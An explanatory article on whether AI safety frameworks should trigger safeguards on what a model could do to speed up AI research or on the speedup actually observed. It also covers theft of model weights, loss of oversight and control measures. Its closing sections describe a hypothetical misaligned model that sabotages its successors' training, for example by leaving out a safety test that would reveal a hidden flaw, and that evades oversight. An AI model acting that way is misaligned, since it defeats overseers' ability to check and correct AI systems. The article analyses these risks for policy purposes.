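# Potential versus realized acceleration as the trigger for safeguards on AI research automation

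## What is the difference between potential and realized acceleration?

Potential and realized acceleration both measure how much an AI model speeds up AI research. Potential acceleration is the speedup a company would get if it used the model for research as fully as it could. Realized acceleration is the speedup it gets from the way it uses the model now. The two can differ a lot, since a company may have a very capable model and hardly use it for research. Several AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models speed up AI research enough, and a company can tie such a promise to either measure.

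### Safety frameworks and thresholds

The promises appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of model capability or use to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first version of its framework that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The early frameworks were voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use.

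A threshold is the condition under which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea with METR, explains that training a model with capabilities X is not safe unless the company has mitigations Y in place. The hope was that a company that adopted such a rule would hurry to get Y ready.

A trigger is the evidence or event that counts as meeting the threshold. For weapons, the natural trigger is a test of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and waiting for an attack before treating that threshold as met would defeat its purpose. AI research, by contrast, happens inside the company, where staff can watch whether it is speeding up, so the company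 can base the trigger on either what a model could do or what it has done.

Most safeguards are either security measures or deployment measures. Security measures guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model. Deployment measures, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access, limit what people can do with the model. At its AI-research threshold, Anthropic also plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI-development work and use AI systems to search the logs for signs of trouble. It would also check systematically whether its models behave as intended and write risk reports for an outside expert to review.

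That list does not include an automatic halt to research. The older versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the steps it will take whatever its competitors do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in models of this strength and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

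### Why companies treat faster research as a risk

The companies list faster AI research alongside weapons because it could affect how soon other threats arrive. Anthropic reasons that automated AI research could, by itself, speed up progress so much that all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites some economic models which predict that many years of progress at the current rate could fit into months.

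Suppose a company needs a year to build a safeguard, and the dangerous ability it guards against is also a year away at the current pace of research. If the pace doubles, the ability arrives after six months, when the safeguard is only half built. Legislatures and inspectors have the same problem, and they usually start later. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that research ability in its models may, without proper management, reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks".

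So a company can meet a threshold of this sort well before a catastrophe becomes likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as an early warning. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

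### The three quantities

All the quantities here are multiples of a baseline pace, the rate of AI progress before AI contributed much to AI research, so a value of 2 means twice that pace. Anthropic's demanding version of the baseline covers both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shortens this to the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much.

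Potential acceleration is the factor by which AI progress would speed up over the baseline pace if a developer fully used a model for research. The developer may never use the model that fully.

Realized acceleration is the factor by which actual AI use speeds up AI progress over the baseline pace. A company that speeds up only by buying more chips has no realized acceleration. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* that METR's researchers credited AI with much of the gain. Only the part of the gain due to AI counts as realized acceleration.

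Expected acceleration is a forecast of realized acceleration that a company uses as a trigger before anyone has observed the speedup. In November 2026, for example, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had met its AI-research threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

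A simple formula connects the potential and the realized quantity:

R = 1 + a(P − 1)

Here P is potential acceleration, R is realized acceleration, and 1 is the baseline pace. Adoption, a, is how much the developer's staff and systems use the model for research, on a scale from 0 to 1. P − 1 is the extra speed the model could add, and a is the share of that speed the developer gets.

Take a model that could double the pace, so that P = 2. If nobody uses it, a = 0 and R = 1 + 0 × 1 = 1: research goes on at the baseline pace, however good the model is. At half adoption, R = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Only at full adoption does R reach 2, and there the potential and the realized figure coincide. A much stronger model, with P = 6, gives a different column:

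| Adoption (a) | R when P = 2 | R when P = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |

The value 1.5 appears in both columns. A company that measures a speedup of 1.5 may have a modest model in wide use or a very powerful one that it has barely begun to use, and the measurement alone does not show which.

The straight line is a simplification. Some research steps can't start until others finish, so speeding up only some of them helps less than the line implies. If half of the work runs at double speed and the other half must follow at the old speed, the whole job goes about 1.33 times as fast, not 1.5. It is therefore safer to read *a* as the share of the possible gain that a company captures than as the share of tasks it gives to a model.

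### What decides adoption

In real companies, adoption involves more than staff choosing to use a tool. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its research and development AI performs. According to a summary in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that people set a high-level goal and checked the result, while the model did most of the work in between. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and it did none of the measured work with full autonomy. These figures are shares of work, so they cannot be used directly as *a* in the formula, but they show how quickly use can grow.

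Computing power is one limit. Each working copy of a model occupies chips, and Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running on research and engineering at any moment in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do, and so get more out of the same models. P also depends on computing power, because "fully used" has no single meaning until someone specifies how many chips the model gets and how many remain for the experiments it proposes.

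Acceleration also depends on workflows. Google expects it to come from systems of models integrated with workflows rather than from a model alone. A model that writes good experiments adds little if each one has to wait for a person to approve it.

Company rules can also keep R below P. Suppose a company makes its staff wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. During those two weeks, the model's adoption for that research is 0, so it contributes nothing to R, but its P is the same as it will be on day 15.

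### What it means to double the pace

Anthropic's threshold is based on a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. Progress multiplies from year to year, so the gain over two years is the yearly gain squared rather than twice the yearly gain.

Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power for training grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient, for a combined 9x "effective scaleup". A second year at that pace brings the total to 81x. Doubling the pace therefore gives roughly 81x in a single year, rather than 18x. More generally, an acceleration of R gives a yearly gain of 9 raised to the power R, so an acceleration of 1.5 gives 27x.

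In the same example, suppose AI improves only the algorithms and computing power keeps growing at 3x a year. A doubling would then require algorithms to improve 27x in one year, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the baseline pace. Anthropic does not require AI to account for all of the doubling, but it must be plausible that automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part.

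Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress because, as Anthropic notes, progress does not necessarily double when research inputs do. The amount of code merged is an even less direct measure of progress. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), writing for METR, concluded from this only that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with the modeling.

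### The problem with each trigger

A company that ties its safeguards to potential acceleration has to estimate P while adoption is still well short of 1. It can test the model on research tasks or ask its staff how much faster they could work, but it cannot check the estimate against actual results until it uses the model fully. If the estimate is too high, the company adopts expensive safeguards too early. Google's framework explicitly weighs strong security against the harm it may do to innovation. An estimate that is too low leaves the company working as before when the model should have led it to add safeguards.

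With a trigger on realized acceleration, the company has something to measure, but it acts only after the speedup has happened. The clearest evidence of faster progress is a series of finished models that improve faster than earlier ones did, and the research behind those models is over by the time they exist. In a filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterward.

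A low measured speedup is also weak reassurance. In the table, the company with P = 2 would need full adoption to reach a doubling, but the company with P = 6 and a speedup of 1.5 needs only to raise adoption from 0.1 to 0.2. Given how far Anthropic's use of Claude moved between February and August, that rise could plausibly happen within weeks.

Expected acceleration lets a company act before the speedup shows in finished models. To forecast R, though, the company must either estimate what its next models could do and how widely it will use them, or assume that the recent trend will continue. Zinner points out that Anthropic's November filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

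## Do the companies' frameworks say "could" or "does"?

The companies use both. Google has one threshold for a model that can do its researchers' work and a separate one for a model that has already sped research up. OpenAI accepts either kind of proof for its highest level. Anthropic started in 2024 with a speedup that it had "observed or projected". In February 2026 it switched to one that a model "could" bring about, and five weeks later to one that it would "observe or expect".

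The choice between "could" and "does" matters most when a company has a strong model that it hardly uses. If a company's model could triple the pace of AI progress (P = 3) but its adoption is only 0.1 (a = 0.1), its realized acceleration is R = 1 + a(P − 1) = 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. That company has crossed a threshold that requires a model able to double the pace, but it is far from one that requires the pace to have doubled.

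### Doing the researchers' work

The clearest use of "can" is in the automation level of version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026. A model reaches that level when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. The level would apply even if Google had not handed any team's work over to the model.

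The phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean every team or at least one team, and some teams' work must be much easier to automate than others'. The stricter reading seems more likely. Google recommends more security here than at its other research level because whoever held such a model could soon build far more powerful ones, and that concern would make little sense if the model could replace only the most routine team.

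Early versions of Anthropic's framework set a much lower bar. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic asked whether a model could fully automate the work of one entry-level remote researcher, "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1, in March 2025, made this a separate level, AI R&D-4. By version 2.2, two months later, Anthropic still used this threshold but no longer mentioned representative tasks or stated another way to test for the ability. A model at AI R&D-4 needed security that could protect its weights from non-state attackers, along with a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals.

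Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher test in version 3.0, in February 2026. Some of the risks it covered now fall under a neighbouring threshold, for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. Version 3.1, in April, brought replacement back at a much larger scale. Anthropic now treats its research threshold as met if its models "would be able to fully substitute" for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, meaning within a factor of 5. This replacement route tests potential, since the models only have to be able to do the work, and it does not mention speed.

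Google and Anthropic therefore differ on both scale and cost. If a research staff costs $1 billion a year and models could do all its work for $4 billion, that would satisfy Anthropic's condition on cost. Google asks for "approximately comparable" costs, so it would probably not count a team that cost four times as much to automate as to employ. But Google's condition applies to teams, while Anthropic's applies to the whole research staff, so a model that could replace most of the staff but not the most senior scientists would not meet Anthropic's replacement condition.

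OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) has two levels for "AI self-improvement", the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that improves the system itself. A model reaches the lower level, High, when its "impact is equivalent to" giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The comparison is with the same researchers in 2024.

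OpenAI's High threshold is more naturally read as referring to a model's potential impact. OpenAI describes its thresholds in general as things that a system "might be able to" do or help someone do, and it tests models before release, when they have had little chance to have an impact. On this reading, a model that could triple the pace of progress would surely qualify. The word "impact" does suggest actual use, because an assistant nobody consults has no impact, and on that reading the low-use company might not be at High.

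OpenAI gives no speed figure for the High level. Giving each researcher an assistant as productive as they are might at most double the work that gets done, and progress would probably rise by less than that. High is therefore likely to come before Anthropic's doubling of the pace. This fits OpenAI's stated purpose for the level. By the time a model reaches High, the company wants to have made real progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need at the next level. High itself requires only stronger security controls.

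The next level is Critical, for a model "capable of recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. One of the two ways to meet it, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". This indicator has no numerical threshold and doesn't require any speedup to have happened. If OpenAI built such an agent and barely used it, it would still be at Critical and would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI said it had no model at the Critical level in any category.

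### Having sped research up

OpenAI's other test for Critical is a lagging indicator. A model meets it if it causes "a generational model improvement" (for example, from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and if this pace can continue for several months.

Four weeks is a fifth of the baseline time in this example, so the baseline is a generation every twenty weeks. Three months at the faster speed would produce about three generations, or some sixty weeks of progress at the 2024 pace. R in the formula is therefore 5, while Anthropic's threshold needs only R = 2. With the 9x yearly gain that Anthropic uses as an example, doubling the pace gives 81x in a year, while going five times as fast gives 9 to the fifth power, about 59,000x. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations, not computing power, but the two companies'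 ideas of a dramatic speedup are far apart.

Google's acceleration level also concerns acceleration that has already happened. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google does not specify how much is substantial or which years count as historical, so readers could disagree about whether a 30% speedup qualifies.

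The level also fits awkwardly into the rest of Google's framework. Google defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm, but a record of use is not a capability. If the low-use company's model were copied to another company, the copy would have the same abilities but no record of use. The same is true of a stolen copy, and P would be 3 for a thief with enough computing power, however little the model's maker had used it.

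Google also reasons that a model below all its levels poses an acceptable risk because it should not have the capabilities that severe harm requires. This reasoning holds when a level is about what a model can do, but not when the model is below the level only because nobody has used it much. The automation level solves this problem only for models that can take over a team's work completely.

OpenAI avoids the problem by treating a speedup as one of two possible ways to prove the same ability, while Google defines its acceleration level by the speedup itself.

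Google's framework has covered machine-learning research since version 1.0, published in May 2024, which also set critical levels in autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for the research levels. Google's list of changes for version 3.1 includes no change to the wording of the acceleration or automation level.

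Google did change which internal uses of a model need safeguards once the model has reached one of these levels. Version 3.0, from September 2025, required Google to assess that it had reduced the risk enough before releasing the model outside the company or deploying it internally on a large scale. In version 3.1, "large scale" became "high-risk", and one of Google's examples of a high-risk internal use is automating machine-learning research. The rule now covers a small team that automates its own research with such a model, which Google could have argued was too small a use to count under the older wording. Neither version requires these safeguards for further development of the model.

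### Observing or expecting a speedup

Anthropic's pace threshold has changed more than any other wording here, and it has to be read version by version.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, had no threshold for AI research. It had one for models that could copy themselves and adapt on their own, which Anthropic later downgraded to a checkpoint that prompts more testing. Version 2.0 added a research threshold, which a model could meet either by automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective training compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A model with ten times the effective compute of another performs as if it had been trained with ten times the computing power, even if the gain came from better methods.

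Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35x a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It got this figure by multiplying 4.2x from more computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements made after the main training run. The 3x was an informal estimate. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 squared, or 1,225x. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000x.

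Later versions use 81x as their example. Both figures describe a doubling of the pace, but the later one is much lower, mostly because it is measured differently. It starts from 9x a year and leaves out improvements after training.

Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic would treat the threshold as met if it "observed or projected" growth of this size in "the world's most capable model", whoever had made it. The threshold was nominally a model's ability to cause acceleration, but the detailed test did not mention the cause of the growth, so on a literal reading the industry could have met it simply by buying far more chips. In version 2.1, Anthropic made this half of the threshold a separate level, AI R&D-5, which called for security against theft by states, and it kept the same test in version 2.2.

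Version 3.0 changed the wording. Anthropic would now treat the threshold as met once it judged that a model "could compress" into one year the amount of AI progress that had taken two years between 2018 and 2024. This is a test of potential acceleration, since nobody has to observe a speedup, and the low-use company with P = 3 would have met the threshold.

That wording lasted from February 24 to April 2, 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic set out the replacement route described above and, as an alternative, a pace route. The pace route applies if "we observe or expect" progress in AI's aggregate capabilities at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. This version also added the requirement that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, which fixed the 2024 omission because buying chips would no longer be enough.

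Anthropic (2026) explained the change in its log of policy updates. Readers had noticed that the February sentence could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic wanted to make clear that it meant the rate of progress. It called the update minor and said that it did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

That explanation covers what has to double, but not the change from "a model could" to "we observe or expect" in the same edit. For the low-use company, this change determines whether it has crossed the threshold. Its realized acceleration is 1.2, so the pace route would apply only if it expected to start using the model much more. The replacement route would apply only if the model could do the work of the entire research staff. Anthropic was a little more forthcoming in the policy's changelog, where it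 described the April edits as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

It is less clear how much the change matters for Anthropic itself. Anthropic uses its models heavily, and a company whose adoption is close to 1 might meet the "could" and "observe" thresholds at about the same time. The wording makes more difference for a model that Anthropic has just finished training or decided to hold back, or for other companies that copy the text.

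Versions 3.2 and 3.3, in April and May, dealt mainly with other matters, including who may ask for outside review and the threshold for biological weapons. In July, version 3.4 changed the research threshold again, after a question came up about what to do if overall AI progress were steady or slowing but Anthropic estimated that it was still much faster than it would have been without AI.

This is awkward when something else slows progress at the same time. Suppose AI progress has been running at 9x a year, and a chip shortage alone would cut it to 3x. If AI tools double that slower pace, progress continues at 9x a year, because doubling a 3x pace gives 3 squared. Under version 3.1, the comparison is with the 3x that Anthropic would expect without AI, so the pace has doubled and the threshold is met, even though an outside observer would see no speedup.

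Anthropic decided that this should not count. In version 3.4, the pace must also be double the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. In the example, meeting the threshold would now require 81x. Anthropic explained that if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI, there may be a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate. It wrote that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

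The change has a drawback. In the example, AI is already doubling the pace of progress, and only the shortage of chips is hiding it. If the shortage ended, progress could jump from 9x to 81x within a year. Version 3.1 would have required Anthropic to act before that happened, but version 3.4 would require this only if Anthropic expected the shortage to end.

In April, a doubling counted only if continuing the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration. Version 3.4, in July, changed this so that greater acceleration had to seem "likely". So even after observing a doubling, Anthropic must also forecast further acceleration before the pace route applies, and a one-time jump that it expects to level off would not count.

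Much depends on the word "expect", which is the least defined of the verbs. Anthropic does not state how far ahead it may look, how confident it must be, or whether it may base the expectation on models that do not exist yet. The 2024 test was somewhat tighter, since it at least put the projected growth within one year. The wording clearly lets the company act before a speedup has happened, and in November 2026 Anthropic based its determination partly on what it expected from future models.

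### The column heading

Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has listed its thresholds in a table under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". In version 2, it used only the term "Capability Threshold", which it defined as a level of AI capability specified in advance.

The broader heading fits the column's contents. The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern what AI systems can help people do. The sabotage threshold covers systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets, so it depends on what a company has let its AI do. The research threshold includes both kinds of condition, since its replacement route depends on capability and its pace route depends mostly on use.

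The text does not yet fully match the heading. In version 3.4, the research entry opens by describing systems that "can fully automate" the work of a large, first-rate research team, or speed it up dramatically, and ends by calling this a "capability threshold". Anthropic has committed to apply the sentence that begins "We will consider this threshold to be met if", which probably does not cover the low-use company, although the opening description read alone seems to.

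### What counts as proof

A company can define its threshold by how much AI could speed up research and still look mainly at how much it already has, or the reverse, so the rules on evidence matter as much as the threshold's wording.

Google allows evidence of realized acceleration for both its research levels. It argues that tests for weapons abilities have to be conservative because other people may work much harder than its own testers to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. It does not expect anyone to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so it may use information about its own progress in speeding up research, in addition to tests, to judge whether it is near or at a level.

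This is reasonable as long as Google is getting most of the benefit its models can provide. Where adoption is low, a company's own progress is a poor guide to what its model could do. Because the automation level is worded as "can", a company relying on its own progress could conclude too early that nothing has changed.

Google also sets alert thresholds slightly before each critical level, to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. In version 3.0, Google could base the alert for the research levels on its own progress instead of on test scores. Version 3.1 describes alert thresholds more generally, as based on test results, expert assessments and other sources. The alert makes the "has been used" level partly forward-looking, which its wording is not. However, an alert triggers an analysis and a response plan, and in some cases the plan may amount to moving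 the alert.

OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can add "deep dives", such as studies by outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, not just the scores, and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The thresholds themselves do not refer to expected capabilities, but OpenAI undertakes to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and it wants extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical.

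Anthropic has changed how it treats doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold. Under version 2, it had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. For AI research, Anthropic could rule out both halves of the threshold at once by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

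On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgment alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced the threshold.

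Since then, Anthropic has treated the research threshold as met only when it determines that the conditions hold. Previously, it had to treat the threshold as met if it couldn't rule that out. This change may matter more than the choice of verb. METR's reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the current threshold. If the 2024 rule had still applied and Anthropic couldn't rule out a crossing, it would have had to act as if the models had crossed it.

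The burden of proof had to change somewhat, because a company can't easily prove that a speedup isn't coming, and the old rule might have left the threshold permanently crossed. But requiring a positive finding gives a company with a commercial interest in answering "no" more room to do so, especially where the finding depends on a word like "expect".

### The wordings side by side

The table lists each wording by its grammatical subject and verb, with the evidence that would satisfy it.

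| Threshold | Subject | Verb | Evidence it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, automation level (version 3.1, 2026) | A model | "can fully automate" | Tests of the model, and Google's own progress in speeding up research |
| Google, acceleration level (version 3.1, 2026) | A model | "has been used" | A substantial speedup that has already resulted from use, with tests to show that the level is near |
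| OpenAI, High (version 2, 2025) | A model's impact | "is equivalent to" | Test scores and an overall judgment |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator (version 2, 2025) | A model | "is capable of" | A superhuman research agent, before any speedup |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator (version 2, 2025) | A model | "causing" | New generations in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
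| Anthropic, automation (version 2.0, 2024) | A model | "fully automate" | Performance on tasks typical of an entry-level researcher |
| Anthropic, acceleration (version 2.0, 2024) | The company | "observed or projected" | Measured or forecast growth in the effective compute of the world's best model |
| Anthropic (version 3.0, February 2026) | A model | "could compress" | An estimate of potential acceleration |
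| Anthropic, pace route (version 3.1, April 2026) | The company | "observe or expect" | A measured or forecast doubling against the pace expected without AI |
| Anthropic, pace route (version 3.4, July 2026) | The company | "observe or expect" | The same, and also a doubling against the fastest extended pace seen without much help from AI |
| Anthropic, replacement route (versions 3.1 to 3.4, 2026) | The company's models | "would be able to fully substitute" | An estimate of what the models could do and what it would cost |

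## Which dangers depend on what a model could do, and which on how it is used?

Theft of a model's weights is dangerous because of what the model could do, even if its developer barely uses it. Sabotage and loss of human oversight depend mainly on how much work and access a company gives its models. Whether society has time to adapt depends on how fast AI across the whole industry is actually progressing.

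A thief can copy a model even if its developer leaves it idle on its servers, so the danger of theft depends on what the model could do. The model can sabotage work or speed up research only when someone runs it, so those dangers depend on how it is used.

### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights may use the model more than its developer does. If a state laboratory stole the model of the low-use company from the previous section and used it for all its research, it might get close to the full potential acceleration of 3, while the company gets only 1.2.

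Stealing a model also benefits the thief before any acceleration starts. A laboratory two years behind the leaders would have a leading model on the day of the theft, and could then use it to speed up its own research.

Insiders pose a similar problem, because one employee can misuse a model even if no colleagues use it. Once models reach its research threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that malicious employees, including the chief executive, could not use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe, even with the highest level of access. Anthropic notes that a company's internal tools may be less restricted than its products.

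Google recommends stronger security against theft for models that could accelerate or automate AI research than for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. Its recommendations follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which grades security by the attackers it should be able to stop. Roughly, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Google recommends level 3 for research acceleration and level 4 for research automation. For the other dangers it recommends "level 2+", which is level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded groups that do not work for a state.

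Google justifies the acceleration level by arguing that someone with unrestricted access to such a model could progress much faster to more powerful models and other dangerous abilities. A theft could therefore damage society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, perhaps for a long time. For cyberattacks, Google argues that automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the harm from a theft, so the cost of higher security is probably not justified. That argument doesn't apply to AI research, because the theft could damage society's ability to adapt.

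Google recommends only level 3 security for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come "from systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If so, the weights by themselves are less useful to a thief, which weakens the case for security that would greatly slow Google's own research. At the automation level, Google drops this argument and recommends exceptional security, even if this substantially hinders innovation. Google warns that a thief with enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond those on its list, which could be catastrophic.

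### Are the weights worth less without the workflow?

Google's remark about workflows is partly right, because a developer's speedup also depends on its tools, data, chips and staff, which a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get. But the theft can matter even if the weights supply only part of the speedup. If they supplied half of the extra speed in the example above, the thief's potential acceleration would be 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2, which would still double the pace. Google does not estimate the real share.

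The thieves who worry people most are also the most likely to have a workflow for using a stolen model. A state with its own AI industry already has engineers, data centres and software for running AI agents, and could put a better model to use fairly quickly. A criminal gang would have much more trouble, but it would also have little use for a model that can do machine-learning research.

Workflows don't take long to build, either. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it. A thief starting from nothing might need longer, but the stolen model could help write the software. Much of a workflow is code and instructions, which a spy who can reach the weights may also be able to take.

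A thief's lack of chips is probably better protection than their lack of a workflow, because a stolen model can do little research without the computing power to run it and test its ideas. This, too, protects against gangs more than against large states.

The remark is therefore a better argument for moderate security against criminals than against states. Level 3 isn't designed to stop a leading state's hackers, so at the acceleration level Google's recommendation would mainly keep out the thieves who could do the least with the model. Google may still be right that level 4 would cost too much at that point, but that has to rest on the cost itself or on the model being too weak to help a state much, and the workflow argument doesn't establish either.

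Timing is a more basic problem, because Google's acceleration level depends on past use. The low-use company could leave a model at weaker security just because its own staff had been slow to adopt it. Nobody can recall a stolen copy if the model later turns out to be more useful than its developer thought.

The recommendations also let Google accept a lower level than recommended if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models. Google stresses that the recommendation works only if the whole field adopts level 4. This makes some sense, because a thief can target the least protected company. But it also means that a model's potential doesn't by itself determine how well Google protects it.

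Anthropic's research threshold has a similar gap, because the low-use company might not meet it by either the pace route or the replacement route. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends security of roughly level 4 for the industry, without promising to reach this alone. The low-use company's model might already need similar protection for another reason, since Anthropic also recommends roughly level 4 for models that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

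### Loss of oversight

Inside the company, the danger grows as staff use models for more of their work. The models produce more code and run more experiments than people can review, so people use other models to check and summarize the results. Eventually, the managers who make the decisions may know only what the models report.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that agents could now delegate hours of work to other agents. It warned that if AI systems came to build their own successors entirely, the risk of humans losing control might increase. In the filing Zinner quotes, it told investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point that no person or group could easily understand or control them.

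Realized acceleration is a poor measure of this danger. If a company replaced its code reviewers with models to save money, its research might go no faster, so R would still be 1, but it would have lost a lot of oversight. Another company might get a speedup of 1.5 from models and lose very little oversight because its staff read every important change.

It would be more useful to track how much work models do without a person checking it, and which systems the models can change. Anthropic's figure for the work that Claude leads is a start, but it doesn't show how carefully people check that work.

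### Sabotage

A model could also do damage on purpose. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this, called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", where "misaligned" means pursuing goals the developer did not intend. The threshold covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. These conditions must together make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

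Reliance and access both depend on the company's choices. The same model could be below this threshold at a company that uses it to answer questions and above it at a company that lets it run training jobs. It could cross the threshold without further training, as soon as its developer gives it new permissions.

Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies, because they may have the chance to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. For example, a model that writes the safety tests for the next model could leave out the one test that would reveal a hidden flaw. The next model would then pass, and staff might give it more access.

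Sabotage requires both ability and opportunity, and a company directly controls the opportunity. The model's abilities still matter, because a model that can't hide its actions will probably get caught. But Anthropic's threshold here is only a "moderate" capacity, which is much less than the ability to do the work of all its researchers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats this danger separately from automated research. Anthropic argues partly that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and partly that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. Some of the safeguards check what models have already done, while others, such as restricted environments and reviews of code changes, can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic judges catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from its own internal use, which is consistent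 with the danger depending on access.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). "Model 2" is an internal model that appeared stronger than Anthropic's best public model and that Anthropic did not plan to release. A safeguard that took effect only on release would not apply to it, although a model used inside the company has more opportunity for sabotage than one that only customers use.

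Google's nearest equivalent, its "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, depends on what a model can do. It applies when a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The definition doesn't include reliance on the model, but Google considers high-risk internal uses when it assesses a model at this level. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it would add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

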